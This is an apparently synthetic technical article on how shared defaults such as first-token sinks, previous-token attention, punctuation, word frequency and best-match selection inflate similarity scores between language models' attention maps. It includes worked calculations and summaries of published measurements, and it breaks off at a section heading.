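# How much of the similarity between language models' attention maps comes from position, sinks and word frequency

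## Attention maps and what it takes to compare them across models

An attention map is a table of numbers that a language model computes as it processes a text. It records how strongly each piece of the text, or token, draws on itself and on the tokens before it. Models from different developers, with different training data, often produce similar maps for the same text. Some of this similarity arises because nearly all trained models give much of their attention to the first token, the previous token, nearby tokens, punctuation, and unusually common or rare words. Two models with little else in common would still produce similar maps for this reason, so similar maps alone don't show that the models have learned to process language in the same way.

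### From text to a table of weights

Each language model comes with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens: whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads side by side, and each head produces its own attention map. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced this design, the transformer, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), with eight heads per layer. Later models have many more. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, count 336 heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, so one text yields 336 maps.

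A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key is a raw score for how well *j* matches what *i* needs. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into weights by exponentiating every score and dividing by the total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for } j > i.$$

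Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Dot products of vectors with more entries vary more widely, so without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ the softmax would tend to put nearly all the weight on one token. The head's output for token *i* is the average of the value vectors, weighted by $a_{ij}$.

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. It prevents a model in training from seeing the next token, which it has to predict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the mask as a matrix added to the scores before the softmax. Vaswani and colleagues set the masked scores to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. Either way, the map is lower triangular, with zeros above the diagonal, and each row sums to one.

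Take the text "Dogs barked." and a tokenizer that cuts it into "Dogs", "bark", "ed" and the period. One head might give this map (with invented numbers):

| attention from | to "Dogs" | to "bark" | to "ed" | to "." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "bark" | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| "ed" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| "." | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For the last row, suppose the scaled scores are 2, 0.5, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 12.76, gives the four weights. No permitted weight is exactly zero, because exponentials are always positive. The weights in a row must also sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to collect. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the buildup of attention on unimportant tokens to this constraint.

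Each column holds the attention one token receives. Averaging each column over the four rows gives 0.770, 0.135, 0.075 and 0.020, and averaging these values over all heads gives the model's per-token profile. Maiorca and colleagues, who work with such profiles, transpose the table, so its columns sum to one. They also weight each head's attention by the size of the vector the head passes on from the attended token.

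A default is a habit of attention that depends on position or on the kind of token, and hardly on what the text says. Five matter here:

- The first token is often an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever it means.
- In previous-token attention, each token attends to the one just before it.
- Local-window attention spreads over a short stretch of recent tokens.
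- Periods, commas and other separators receive more attention than their meaning would suggest.
- Some attention follows word frequency, singling out words by how common or rare they are.

The invented head above combines a sink on "Dogs" with some previous-token attention. Researchers noticed several of these patterns early. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) described heads that attend to the previous token and heads that attend to periods and commas. They also found heads that attend to the next token, which is possible because BERT has no causal mask.

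### Carrying maps across tokenizers

A tokenizer that keeps "barked" whole splits the same text into three tokens, so the map is a three-by-three table. We can't correlate this with a four-by-four table until we convert both maps to units that the two models share.

Clark and colleagues convert attention between tokens into attention between words by summing the attention *to* a split word's pieces and averaging the attention *from* them. In the example, adding the columns for "bark" and "ed" makes their rows (0.83, 0.17) and (0.67, 0.33). Averaging those rows gives "barked" 0.75 on "Dogs" and 0.25 on itself. Every row still sums to one. However, the 0.24 from "ed" to "bark" was previous-token attention, and the conversion turns it into attention from a word to itself. The conversion will therefore remove more previous-token attention for a tokenizer that splits many words than for one that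 splits few.

Characters are a finer common unit. Maiorca and colleagues copy each token's value onto every character it covers, so long words count for more than short ones. They score a document only on the characters that all the models reached. In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead divide a token's score evenly among its characters and then add up the character scores within each word, which keeps the total unchanged. Their scores are attributions, which estimate how much each input token contributed to an answer, but the method would work just as well for a per-token profile.

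*Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) describes a third option, which is to cut the text into segments whose boundaries never fall inside a token of either tokenizer, and to use the attention from each segment's last token as the attention from the whole segment. Liang and colleagues keep at most the first 50 words of each sentence and resize every map, as if it were an image, to 50 by 50 cells. They then blank out the upper triangle again, because resizing spreads some weight into it that would reveal how many tokens the sentence had. This method is convenient but imprecise, because a cell of the resized map no longer corresponds to any particular word.

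### Heads without counterparts

The second, harder obstacle is matching heads and layers across models. Even when two models have the same number of layers and heads, there is no reason for head 13 of layer 30 to do the same job in both. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) give the algebraic reason in *LEMON*. A layer concatenates its heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one matrix. Reordering the heads, and the blocks of that matrix to match, leaves the layer's function exactly the same, so head numbers are arbitrary labels. Layers do come in a fixed order, but the tenth layer is near the end of a twelve-layer model and only a quarter of the way through a forty-layer one.

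Bar-Shalom and colleagues showed the mismatch using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one token, they computed in each head a feature of the attention weights that other researchers had proposed for detecting hallucinations (statements that a model makes up). At layer 30, head 13, the feature was near its maximum in Llama and vanished in Mistral. Across all 1,024 pairs of heads with the same layer and head number, the correlation was 0.04. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) studies how models handle subject-verb agreement in several languages. It measures similarity between languages within each model and compares only those results across models, not head coordinates.

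The crudest solution is averaging. In their simplest version, Liang and colleagues average the heads within each layer and then average the layers, which leaves one map per model. This hides differences between heads. If one head attends to the subject and another to the verb, their mean is the same as that of two heads that each split their attention evenly between the two.

Matching compares attention maps head by head. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) scores each head against every head in the same layer of a retrained copy of the model and keeps the best score. This can match two heads to the same partner. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) prevents this by using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to pair heads one to one. Keeping the best of many scores also tends to inflate the result by chance.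 When Bali and colleagues searched all layers for each head's match, the scores rose slightly, which they attributed to the larger pool of candidates.

Summaries avoid the pairing problem. A per-token profile has one number per token, regardless of how many heads the model has. It shows which tokens receive attention but not which tokens the attention came from.

### Scoring the similarity

Cosine similarity takes two maps, writes each as one long list of numbers, *u* and *v*, and computes

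$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

The score equals 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they put weight in entirely different places. It cannot fall below 0 because attention weights are never negative. Bali and colleagues average this score over their test prompts.

Spearman correlation ignores the sizes of the numbers and compares their order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of item *i* in two lists of *n* items without ties, then

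$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones and averages zero for unrelated ones. Maiorca and colleagues apply it to per-token profiles after subtracting the values predicted from each token's position in the document.

Cosine similarity and Spearman correlation can differ widely on the same data. Suppose the attention row for the period in "Dogs barked." is 0.58, 0.13, 0.21, 0.08 in one model and 0.50, 0.12, 0.08, 0.30 in a second. The cosine similarity between the rows is 0.91, but the Spearman correlation is 0.20. The cosine is high because both rows put most of their weight on the first token. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the four weights, and the third and fourth tokens swap ranks between the models.

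Retrieval accuracy measures how often one model's attention map of a text can be used to find another model's map of the same text. Liang and colleagues test this on 1,000 sentences. They take each map from one model as a query, compare it with all 1,000 maps from the other model using SSIM (a standard measure of image similarity), and rank the results. Hits@1 is the share of queries for which the map of the same sentence ranks first, and Hits@5 is the share for which it ranks in the top five. Guessing would give 0.1% and 0.5%. An attention pattern that looks the same in every text hardly improves these scores, because it raises the similarity of the right and wrong candidates alike. But punctuation falls in different places in different sentences, so two models that merely attend to commas could still score rather well.

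### A floor and a ceiling

A raw score of 0.9 may be impressive or trivial, depending on the floor (also called the null baseline). The floor is the score to expect when two models share only specified defaults, or nothing.

Studies of single models show how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a result. Clark and colleagues tested whether individual BERT heads pick out grammatical relations. One head linked nouns that modify another noun to the right word 70.4% of the time, but always choosing the next word is right 70.2% of the time, so this result is little evidence of anything beyond position. The evidence is stronger for another head, which linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, while always choosing the word at the best fixed distance was right 40.0% of the time.

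The same problem arises with hidden representations, the vectors that pass between layers. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports agreement of 0.90 and 0.93 between five models at the embedding layer, where a model has only looked up its tokens. Any two models would agree there because the texts share words, and the researchers do not count this as shared processing. But their null at the final layer, random re-pairing, gives scores centered on zero, and against that baseline agreement due to shared vocabulary would look like a major finding. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues more generally that raw similarity scores are misleading without a calibrated zero point. After calibration, much of the convergence between models that earlier work had reported reflected the width and depth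 of the networks, but the models still agreed about which items are close neighbors.

Many baselines are possible, and each controls only for the effects it includes. Maiorca and colleagues compare a model's profile for one document with the other models' average profile for a different document and get a similarity of 0.015. This rules out a generic shape common to all texts, but not a shared response to the particular text's commas or rare words, which fall in different places in a different document.

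The ceiling comes from retraining the same model with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights or the order of the data but not the design. In ten such runs of Pythia-410M, Maiorca and colleagues found that each run's profile agreed with the average of the other nine at 0.942. They compare their score of 0.867 between different models with this figure rather than with 1. The ceiling also varies by layer. In an eight-layer model, Bali and colleagues could match heads across retrained copies almost perfectly in the first layer, but only at about 0.70 in the fifth. A model and its chat-tuned version, which starts from the same trained weights, can agree more closely than two separate training runs, so the ceiling is not a strict limit.

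With both references, we can ask, for a given text and score, how far two models' agreement is above the floor set by position, sinks, punctuation and word frequency, and how close it is to the ceiling.

The answer matters for the universality hypothesis, a central claim in interpretability (the study of how models work inside) that different models learn the same mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes a weak form, in which models share algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the representations themselves converge. It lists recurring attention patterns among the evidence for the weak form. If the strong form holds, findings about one model may carry over to others more readily, which would spare safety researchers from starting again with each new release. Bali and colleagues warn that a circuit (a small group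 of components that carries out a task) may be an accident of one training run if nobody has looked for it in others. Similar attention maps don't necessarily resolve this concern. Two models may share a first-token sink, but that gives no reason to expect that a head which links pronouns to names in one model has an equivalent in the other.

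## Why unrelated attention maps score as similar

The cosine similarity of two attention maps is 0 only if no cell has weight in both. That hardly ever happens, because every permitted weight is positive and every row sums to one. Even maps of random numbers score well above zero, and a shared sink or shared attention to the previous token can bring the score close to 1. The calculations below are original except where a paper is cited.

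### The floor for random maps

Suppose that a token can attend to *n* tokens and that two models each draw a row of weights at random, with every possible row equally likely. Each weight then averages 1/*n*. The rows are independent, so the product of their two weights on any one token averages 1/*n*², and the dot product over all *n* tokens averages 1/*n*. The square of a single weight averages 2/(*n*(*n*+1)), so the squared length of a row averages 2/(*n*+1). Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives

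$$\cos \approx \frac{1/n}{2/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{2n}.$$

This is 0.55 for ten tokens and approaches one half for long rows. Dividing one average by another only approximates the exact average, and the result is slightly low for very short rows. For two tokens, the formula gives 0.75 instead of 0.78.

A causal map has one row of each length from 1 to *n*. Flattening the map into one long list adds up the dot products and the squared lengths of all these rows:

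$$\cos \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2/(i+1)} = \frac{H(n)}{2\,(H(n+1)-1)},$$

where $H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ is the harmonic number.

| tokens in the text | cosine of two random maps | the same without the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Short texts have a higher floor mainly because of the first row. The first token can attend only to itself, so this row is a single 1 in every model. It supplies 34% of the dot product in a ten-token text and 22% in a fifty-token text. The next few rows also can't differ much between models, and they contribute more to the dot product than later rows because their weights are larger.

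This matters for comparisons between texts of different lengths. Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to six lengths, from 5 to 50 words, and matched heads across retrained copies of a model at each length. The scores fell sharply as the prompts got longer, which they attributed to more variable interactions between tokens. But scores for random maps would also fall, from 0.79 to 0.64 if each word were one token, so some of the decline may come from how the score depends on length.

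Pearson correlation subtracts each map's mean before taking the cosine. Over the lower triangle, this only lowers the expected score for random maps to one half, whatever the length of the text. Every map has larger weights in its short rows than in its long ones, and subtracting a single overall mean leaves that pattern in place. Subtracting 1/*i* from every weight in row *i* brings the expected score to zero.

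Trained heads don't draw their rows at random, and the floor depends on how flat the rows are. If each model spreads a row's attention evenly over *m* random tokens out of *n*, the expected cosine is *m*/*n*. In a fifty-token row, that is 0.1 for heads that attend to 5 tokens and 0.8 for heads that attend to 40. Perfectly flat rows score 1, which is a problem for comparisons with untrained models, whose attention is nearly uniform.

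Averaging heads flattens the rows too. For the mean of *K* independent random heads, the expected cosine between two models' rows is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{n-1}{(n+1)K}}.$$

In a fifty-token row this is 0.51 for single heads, 0.93 for averages of 12 heads and 0.99 for averages of 144, the number of heads in GPT-2 small. Zhao, Li and Zhao (2025), in *IAM*, speed up a large model by reusing a small model's attention maps. As part of the motivation, they plot the average map over all heads and layers for four sizes of Qwen2, and the four plots look strikingly alike. This resemblance is weak evidence of a relationship, because averages over hundreds of unrelated heads would also look alike.

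### How a sink dominates the cosine

Take one row from each of two models. Both give 0.6 to the first token. Each spreads the remaining 0.4 over ten other tokens, at 0.04 apiece, and the two sets of ten have no token in common. The dot product is 0.6² = 0.36, and each row's squared length is 0.36 + 10 × 0.04² = 0.376, so

$$\cos = \frac{0.36}{0.376} = 0.96.$$

Apart from the first token, the two models attend to completely different words, so the cosine without that token is 0. The full score barely reflects this difference because cosine similarity squares the weights, and the first token, with 60% of the attention, accounts for 96% of the squared length.

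More generally, if both rows give a share *s* to the sink and spread the rest evenly over *k* tokens that the other row ignores, then

$$\cos = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2/k}.$$

The score passes 0.5 once *s* exceeds $1/(1+\sqrt{k})$. That takes a sink with 24% of the attention when *k* is 10, but only 9% when *k* is 100. Longer texts therefore lower the floor for random maps and give a sink of a given size more influence on the score. However, sinks may shrink in longer texts, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that its measure of first-token sinks tends to fall with text length.

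A sink can take more than the 0.6 share in the example. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) measured attention in NLLB-200, a translation model, on 1,000 sentences in each of four African languages. The end-of-sentence marker took 78–87% of the attention, and content tokens took 9–17%. These figures don't carry over directly to causal maps because they describe cross-attention, in which the part of the model that writes the translation attends to the source sentence. But with a sink of that size, the two rows in the example would score above 0.99.

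Some heads combine a sink with previous-token attention. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) counts a head as mixed when the two patterns together hold at least 60% of its attention and neither is negligible. Two heads that just meet this threshold, with 0.3 on the first token and 0.3 on the previous one, would have a similarity score of 0.92 even if each spread its remaining 0.4 over ten tokens that the other ignored.

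The heads that are easiest to match in this way may also be the least important. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) scored each head by the average attention it gives to the start-of-text marker, then removed heads one at a time. Removing high-scoring heads consistently had little effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. An average cosine over all heads weights these heads equally with the others, and their cosines are probably among the highest.

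Whether the sink's influence is a flaw depends on the purpose. Zhao and colleagues want to substitute a small model's maps for a large model's, and a substitute without the sink would work poorly. They compared several similarity measures by using each to choose substitutes for the maps in the upper half of Qwen2-72B's layers. The model's log perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, rose from 2.14 to 2.58 when they used cosine to choose maps from Qwen2-0.5B, and to 4.98 when they used Pearson correlation. Cosine is therefore a sensible choice for that task, but a poor one for testing whether two models attend to the same words.

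Subtracting the mean hardly helps in the sink example either, since the Pearson correlation over the 21 tokens is still 0.95. The Spearman correlation is −0.65, because it treats the sink as only one token among 21, and the two models rank the other 20 in opposite ways. The most direct remedy is to delete the first column and rescale each row to sum to one again. Without the rescaling, rows with weak sinks would dominate the flattened map.

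### Why per-token profiles miss previous-token attention

In a pure previous-token head, each token gives all its attention to the one before it, and the first token attends to itself. Two such heads produce the same map for any text of a given length, so the cosine similarity between their maps is 1 even if one model was trained on English novels and the other on computer code.

Two heads that attend to local windows of different sizes score as partly similar because their windows overlap. If one head attends evenly to the last *v* tokens and the other to the last *w*, where *v* < *w*, their cosine similarity is about $\sqrt{v/w}$. Windows of 5 and 10 tokens score 0.71, and a previous-token head scores 0.5 against a window of four.

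The per-token profile hardly reflects any of this. In a pure previous-token map, the first token's column adds up to 2, because it receives attention from itself and from the second token. The last token's column adds up to 0, and every other column adds up to 1. Any head whose weights depend only on distance also gives column sums of 1 away from the ends of the text. Each token there receives the distance-one weight from the next token, the distance-two weight from the token after that, and so on, and these weights add up to 1.

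Two heads can therefore have similar profiles even when their maps barely overlap. For example, the map of a previous-token head matches that of a head in which every token attends only to itself only in the first row. In a fifty-token text, the cosine between these maps is 1/50, or 0.02, while the cosine between their profiles is 0.98.

Previous-token heads add the same amount to every token's total and leave the tokens' order unchanged, so they can't produce a high Spearman correlation between two profiles. This is useful when the aim is to exclude positional patterns, but it also means the correlation can't show that one model has twenty such heads and the other has none.

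Two choices of method can make a previous-token head's flat profile uneven. The weighting that Maiorca and colleagues use gives higher scores to tokens with large vectors. This seems to matter little overall, because agreement is 0.861 without the weights and 0.867 with them. Converting token scores to word scores can also distort the profile. If we add up the token scores within each word, a word split into three tokens gets three times the total of an unsplit word, even when the token profile is perfectly flat. Tokenizers mostly split rare words, so two models could both appear to give rare words extra attention when they only attend to the previous token.

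Profiles also have a positional default of their own, which comes from the causal mask. Every token can attend to the first one, but only the last token can attend to the last. If attention is uniform, token *j* receives an average of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

If every token in a ten-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token receives 0.29 on average and the last receives 0.01. Two models with this uniform attention would rank the tokens identically and get a Spearman correlation of 1. To reduce this effect of position, Maiorca and colleagues convert each attention profile to ranks, divide the document into 50 stretches by relative position, and subtract the average rank within each stretch.

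That correction doesn't remove the effects of punctuation and word frequency, because they vary from one token to the next. If two models rank the same tokens, a fraction *p* of the text, above all the others and otherwise order tokens at random, their expected Spearman correlation in a long text is 3*p*(1−*p*). If the favored tokens are punctuation marks and make up 5% of the text, the correlation is only 0.14. If both models favor the rarer half of the tokens, it is 0.75. A broad preference based on word frequency is thus a much more serious confounder for rank correlations between profiles than a preference for punctuation.

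### Picking the best match

The calculations so far compare one pair of maps chosen in advance. Studies that match heads across models keep the highest of many scores, which inflates the measured similarity further.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives an upper limit on this effect. Let μ be the average score between unrelated items, σ a measure of how widely such scores vary, and *M* the number of candidates. Then

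$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where *C* is a constant, and 3 is large enough. The proof assumes that high scores are at least as rare as under a bell curve, so a given candidate exceeds μ by *t* with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. The probability that at least one of *M* candidates does so is at most *M* times as large. This limit is above 1, and so rules nothing out, until *t* reaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$. Beyond that point it shrinks very quickly, so the expected best score can't be much higher. The candidates needn't be independent, which is important here because heads in the same model often resemble one another.

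We can estimate the size of the inflation, rather than just its upper limit, by assuming that scores are independent and follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 scores is then 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. If scores for unrelated fifty-token maps vary around the floor of 0.64 with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 10 would score about 0.72 and the best of 1,000 about 0.80. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds less than the one before.

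*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also demonstrates the effect by simulation, using hidden representations instead of attention maps. The researchers filled the layers of two artificial models with independent random numbers, compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, and kept the highest similarity score. This maximum was systematically higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2, although the models were unrelated in both cases. Correcting each pair of layers separately did not remove the inflation. The correction has to apply to the maximum itself, as the paper's permutation calibration does.

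The same issue affects the headline figure in *IAM*. Zhao and colleagues flatten the lower triangle of each map in the large model, compute its cosine with every map in the small model, and keep the highest score. Between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B, these best matches average 0.954. That average should be compared with the best match among equally many unrelated maps, which would be higher than the 0.62 that a single pair of random maps would score at 100 tokens, the length to which their method cuts longer prompts. When they paired Qwen2-72B with a small Llama model instead, the average was 0.568. It can fall below 0.62 because trained heads can be more peaked than random rows, and unrelated peaked rows score lower. So 0.954 probably reflects more than selection, but it doesn't separate shared defaults from shared responses to the text.

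The matches suggest that default attention patterns play a large part in the similarity. Zhao and colleagues found that more than 1,200 of the 5,120 heads in Qwen2-72B had the same map from Qwen2-0.5B as their most frequent match. They see this as a sign of redundancy in the large model. A map that matches almost a quarter of all heads is unlikely to capture anything specific, and a plain first-token sink would produce the same result.

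The inflation also depends on whether a study averages scores before or after it selects the best partner. Bali and colleagues average each pair's score over 100 prompts, then pick the best partner. If chance fluctuations are independent from prompt to prompt, averaging makes them ten times smaller, and the inflation shrinks with them. That may be why their scores rose only slightly when they searched all layers instead of one. *IAM* picks a new partner for each prompt, so every prompt's fluctuations add to the score.

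Developers of such methods have noticed that more candidates help. *SmallKV* (2025) uses a small model's maps to make up for information that a large model loses when it drops tokens from memory to save space. With Qwen2.5-14B as the large model, replacing a 0.5-billion-parameter helper with one of 1.5, 3 or 7 billion improved benchmark results by 4.9%, 6.8% and 8.5% on average. The paper attributes this to larger helpers having more maps to choose from, which gives closer matches, and Zhao and colleagues conjecture the same about their own method. But larger helpers are also better language models, so neither experiment shows whether the improvement comes from the larger pool of maps or from a real increase in similarity.

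The table sets out how each habit, and the selection of the best match, affects the two main scores.

| what the models share | cosine between maps | Spearman correlation between per-token profiles |
|---|---|---|
| flat attention | close to 1 | close to 1, unless we remove position |
| first-token sink | 0.96 in the example, with no other overlap | hardly any effect, since the sink is one token among many |
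| previous-token attention | 1 for two pure heads | hardly any effect |
| local-window attention | 0.71 for windows of 5 and 10 tokens | hardly any effect |
| attention to punctuation | rises with the share of attention that punctuation receives | 0.14 if both models put the same 5% of tokens on top |
| preference for rare or common words | rises with the share of attention that the favored words receive | 0.75 if both models favor the same half of the tokens |
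| nothing, but we keep the best of many matches | rises with the number of candidates | rises with the number of candidates |

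## Where attention goes by default in trained models

How much a default attention pattern inflates a similarity score depends on its share of the attention. In measurements of single models, the first-token sink is usually the largest of these patterns, often receiving half of the attention or more. Previous-token attention is strongest in a small share of heads, and there is less evidence about punctuation and word frequency. All of these patterns vary between models, so researchers should measure them in each model they compare.

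### The size of first-token sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted models to process endless text while keeping only recent tokens in memory. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that prediction error jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of memory. Keeping four of those early tokens in memory solved the problem, even though they carried almost no meaning.

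Researchers measure the size of a sink either by the average share of attention that the first token receives or by the sink rate, a measure from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. The sink rate is the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues point out in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) that the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer partly because early tokens have few others to attend to. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average of 34% in an eight-token text, enough to count as a sink, but only 7% in a 64-token text.

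Sinks are very strong in some large models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measured three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 170 prompts with a much stricter threshold of 0.8. The sink rate was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion and 78% in the 405-billion. Two rows that each give at least 0.8 to the first token have a cosine similarity of at least 0.94, however the rest is distributed. Most heads in the largest model would therefore look alike by cosine similarity.

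Many tokenizers add a start-of-text marker, and the sink may depend on it. Kiya and colleagues measured sink rates in five models, two of which have tokenizers that add no marker. They used 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens and a threshold of 0.3.

| model | sink rate with the start marker | sink rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
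| Qwen2-7B | no marker | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1B | no marker | 0.73 |

Without the marker, whatever token comes first becomes a sink in the two Llama models, but hardly does in Mistral. When the researchers swapped the marker with the 16th token, the sink rate in Llama-2-7B was 0.92 at the first position and 0.76 at the 16th. In Mistral, it was 0.17 at the first position and 0.64 at the 16th, so Mistral's sink mostly follows the marker.

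Depending on how a model is trained, its attention sink can require a start marker or form on whatever token comes first. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. A model that always saw a start marker in first position during training had a sink rate of 91% with the marker and 0.05% without it. Removing the marker also raised its loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a separate start marker had a sink rate of 65% on the first token.

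If a researcher leaves out the start-of-sequence marker, Mistral and Llama will appear to attend very differently, although their sinks are about equally common in normal use. When comparing models, it's safer to give each one the input format it had in training before deleting the first column of its attention map.

### Why sinks form

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. Every head averages the tokens' value vectors, and after many layers this would make the tokens' vectors so similar that the model could hardly tell them apart. A sink slows the mixing because the start marker's value vector tends to be small, so attention to it adds very little.

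If a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.02, and a change in one token's value vector changes the head's output by 2% of that amount. If 80% of the attention goes to a sink instead, the other 49 tokens get about 0.004 each, and the same change has only 0.4% of its size in the output. Along a path through two such heads in successive layers, the weights multiply, so the sinks make the effect about 25 times smaller. Barbero and colleagues prove an upper limit on one token's influence on another that sums these products over all paths through the model.

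In an experiment on Gemma 7B, researchers changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The change affected the other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the start marker.

One head in Gemma's first layer uses a sink as an off switch. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In the text examined, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start marker has the smallest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

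If this account is right, bigger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. The Llama figures fit the prediction about size, but they come from only three models. The evidence on text length is better because it comes from an experiment. Barbero and colleagues trained models on the same total number of tokens but cut the text into pieces of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on pieces of 128 tokens and much more common in the models trained on longer pieces, although all the models predicted text about equally well.

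A sink at any position would usefully limit mixing, so something else must explain why it usually falls on the first token. Kiya and colleagues point to the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself, so each head's output for it is just its own value vector. To test this, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, in texts without a start marker. The sink rate at that position rose from about zero to between 0.47 and 0.84 in four models, and from 0.04 to 0.15 in Mistral. Giving the first token's key the position signal of a random later token left its sink largely intact.

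Kiya and colleagues also tested texts that repeat a single token. Attention still spreads over many positions in these texts, but the value vectors are identical, so averaging them doesn't mix any token's output. In Llama-3.2-3B, all positions developed massive activations, the few extremely large entries that usually appear in a sink token's vector. When the researchers inserted a different token, these entries appeared before it and subsided after it. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently, while in Mistral and Pythia the effect was weaker and depended on the tokens.

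But the architecture doesn't guarantee a sink. Rizwan and colleagues removed almost all of the sink from a model of about one million parameters by changing only what they trained it to do. This result may not hold for larger models.

### The circuit behind GPT-2's sink

In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in OpenAI's 2019 model to specific weights. They used the 124-million-parameter version and 300 texts of 40 tokens each, split equally among ordinary language, mathematics problems and code. In layers 4 to 11 of the model's 12, tokens in the second half of a text gave an average of 56% of their attention to the first token.

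The circuit works as follows:

1. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector at the input.
2. The feed-forward network in the first layer, which processes each token separately, turns the first position's vector into one with huge values in three coordinates. Each lies more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
3. In later layers, every head adds a learned constant, the query bias, to all of its queries. The key matrix picks up the three huge coordinates, so the first token's key has a large dot product with this constant.
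4. The constant is the same for every query. It therefore raises every token's score for the first token by the same amount, whatever the text says, and the softmax turns the higher score into a large share of attention.

A modestly higher score can give the first token more than half of the attention. If a token can attend to 30 tokens and all but the first have equal scores, a first-token score that is 3.6 higher gives it 56% of the attention, because $e^{3.6}$ is about 37 and 37/(37 + 29) is 0.56.

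Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step by changing the model and measuring the attention to the first token again.

| change to the model | attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| none | 0.56 |
| remove the query bias | 0.25 |
| give the first token the second position's vector | 0.02 |
| remove all position vectors | 0.10 |
| skip all feed-forward networks | 0.28 |
| make keys ignore the three huge coordinates | 0.37 |
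| make keys ignore three random coordinates | 0.56 |
| erase the first token's own word vector | 0.56 |

The last row shows that the identity of the first token hardly matters in GPT-2, so this sink is a default in the strict sense. Removing the query bias still leaves 0.25, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

None of these parts is necessary in general. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and sinks also appear in models without position vectors and in models without feed-forward networks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training produces sinks through whatever mechanism the architecture allows. Two models can therefore have nearly identical first columns in their attention maps but produce them with different circuits.

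### Models whose sinks shrink or move

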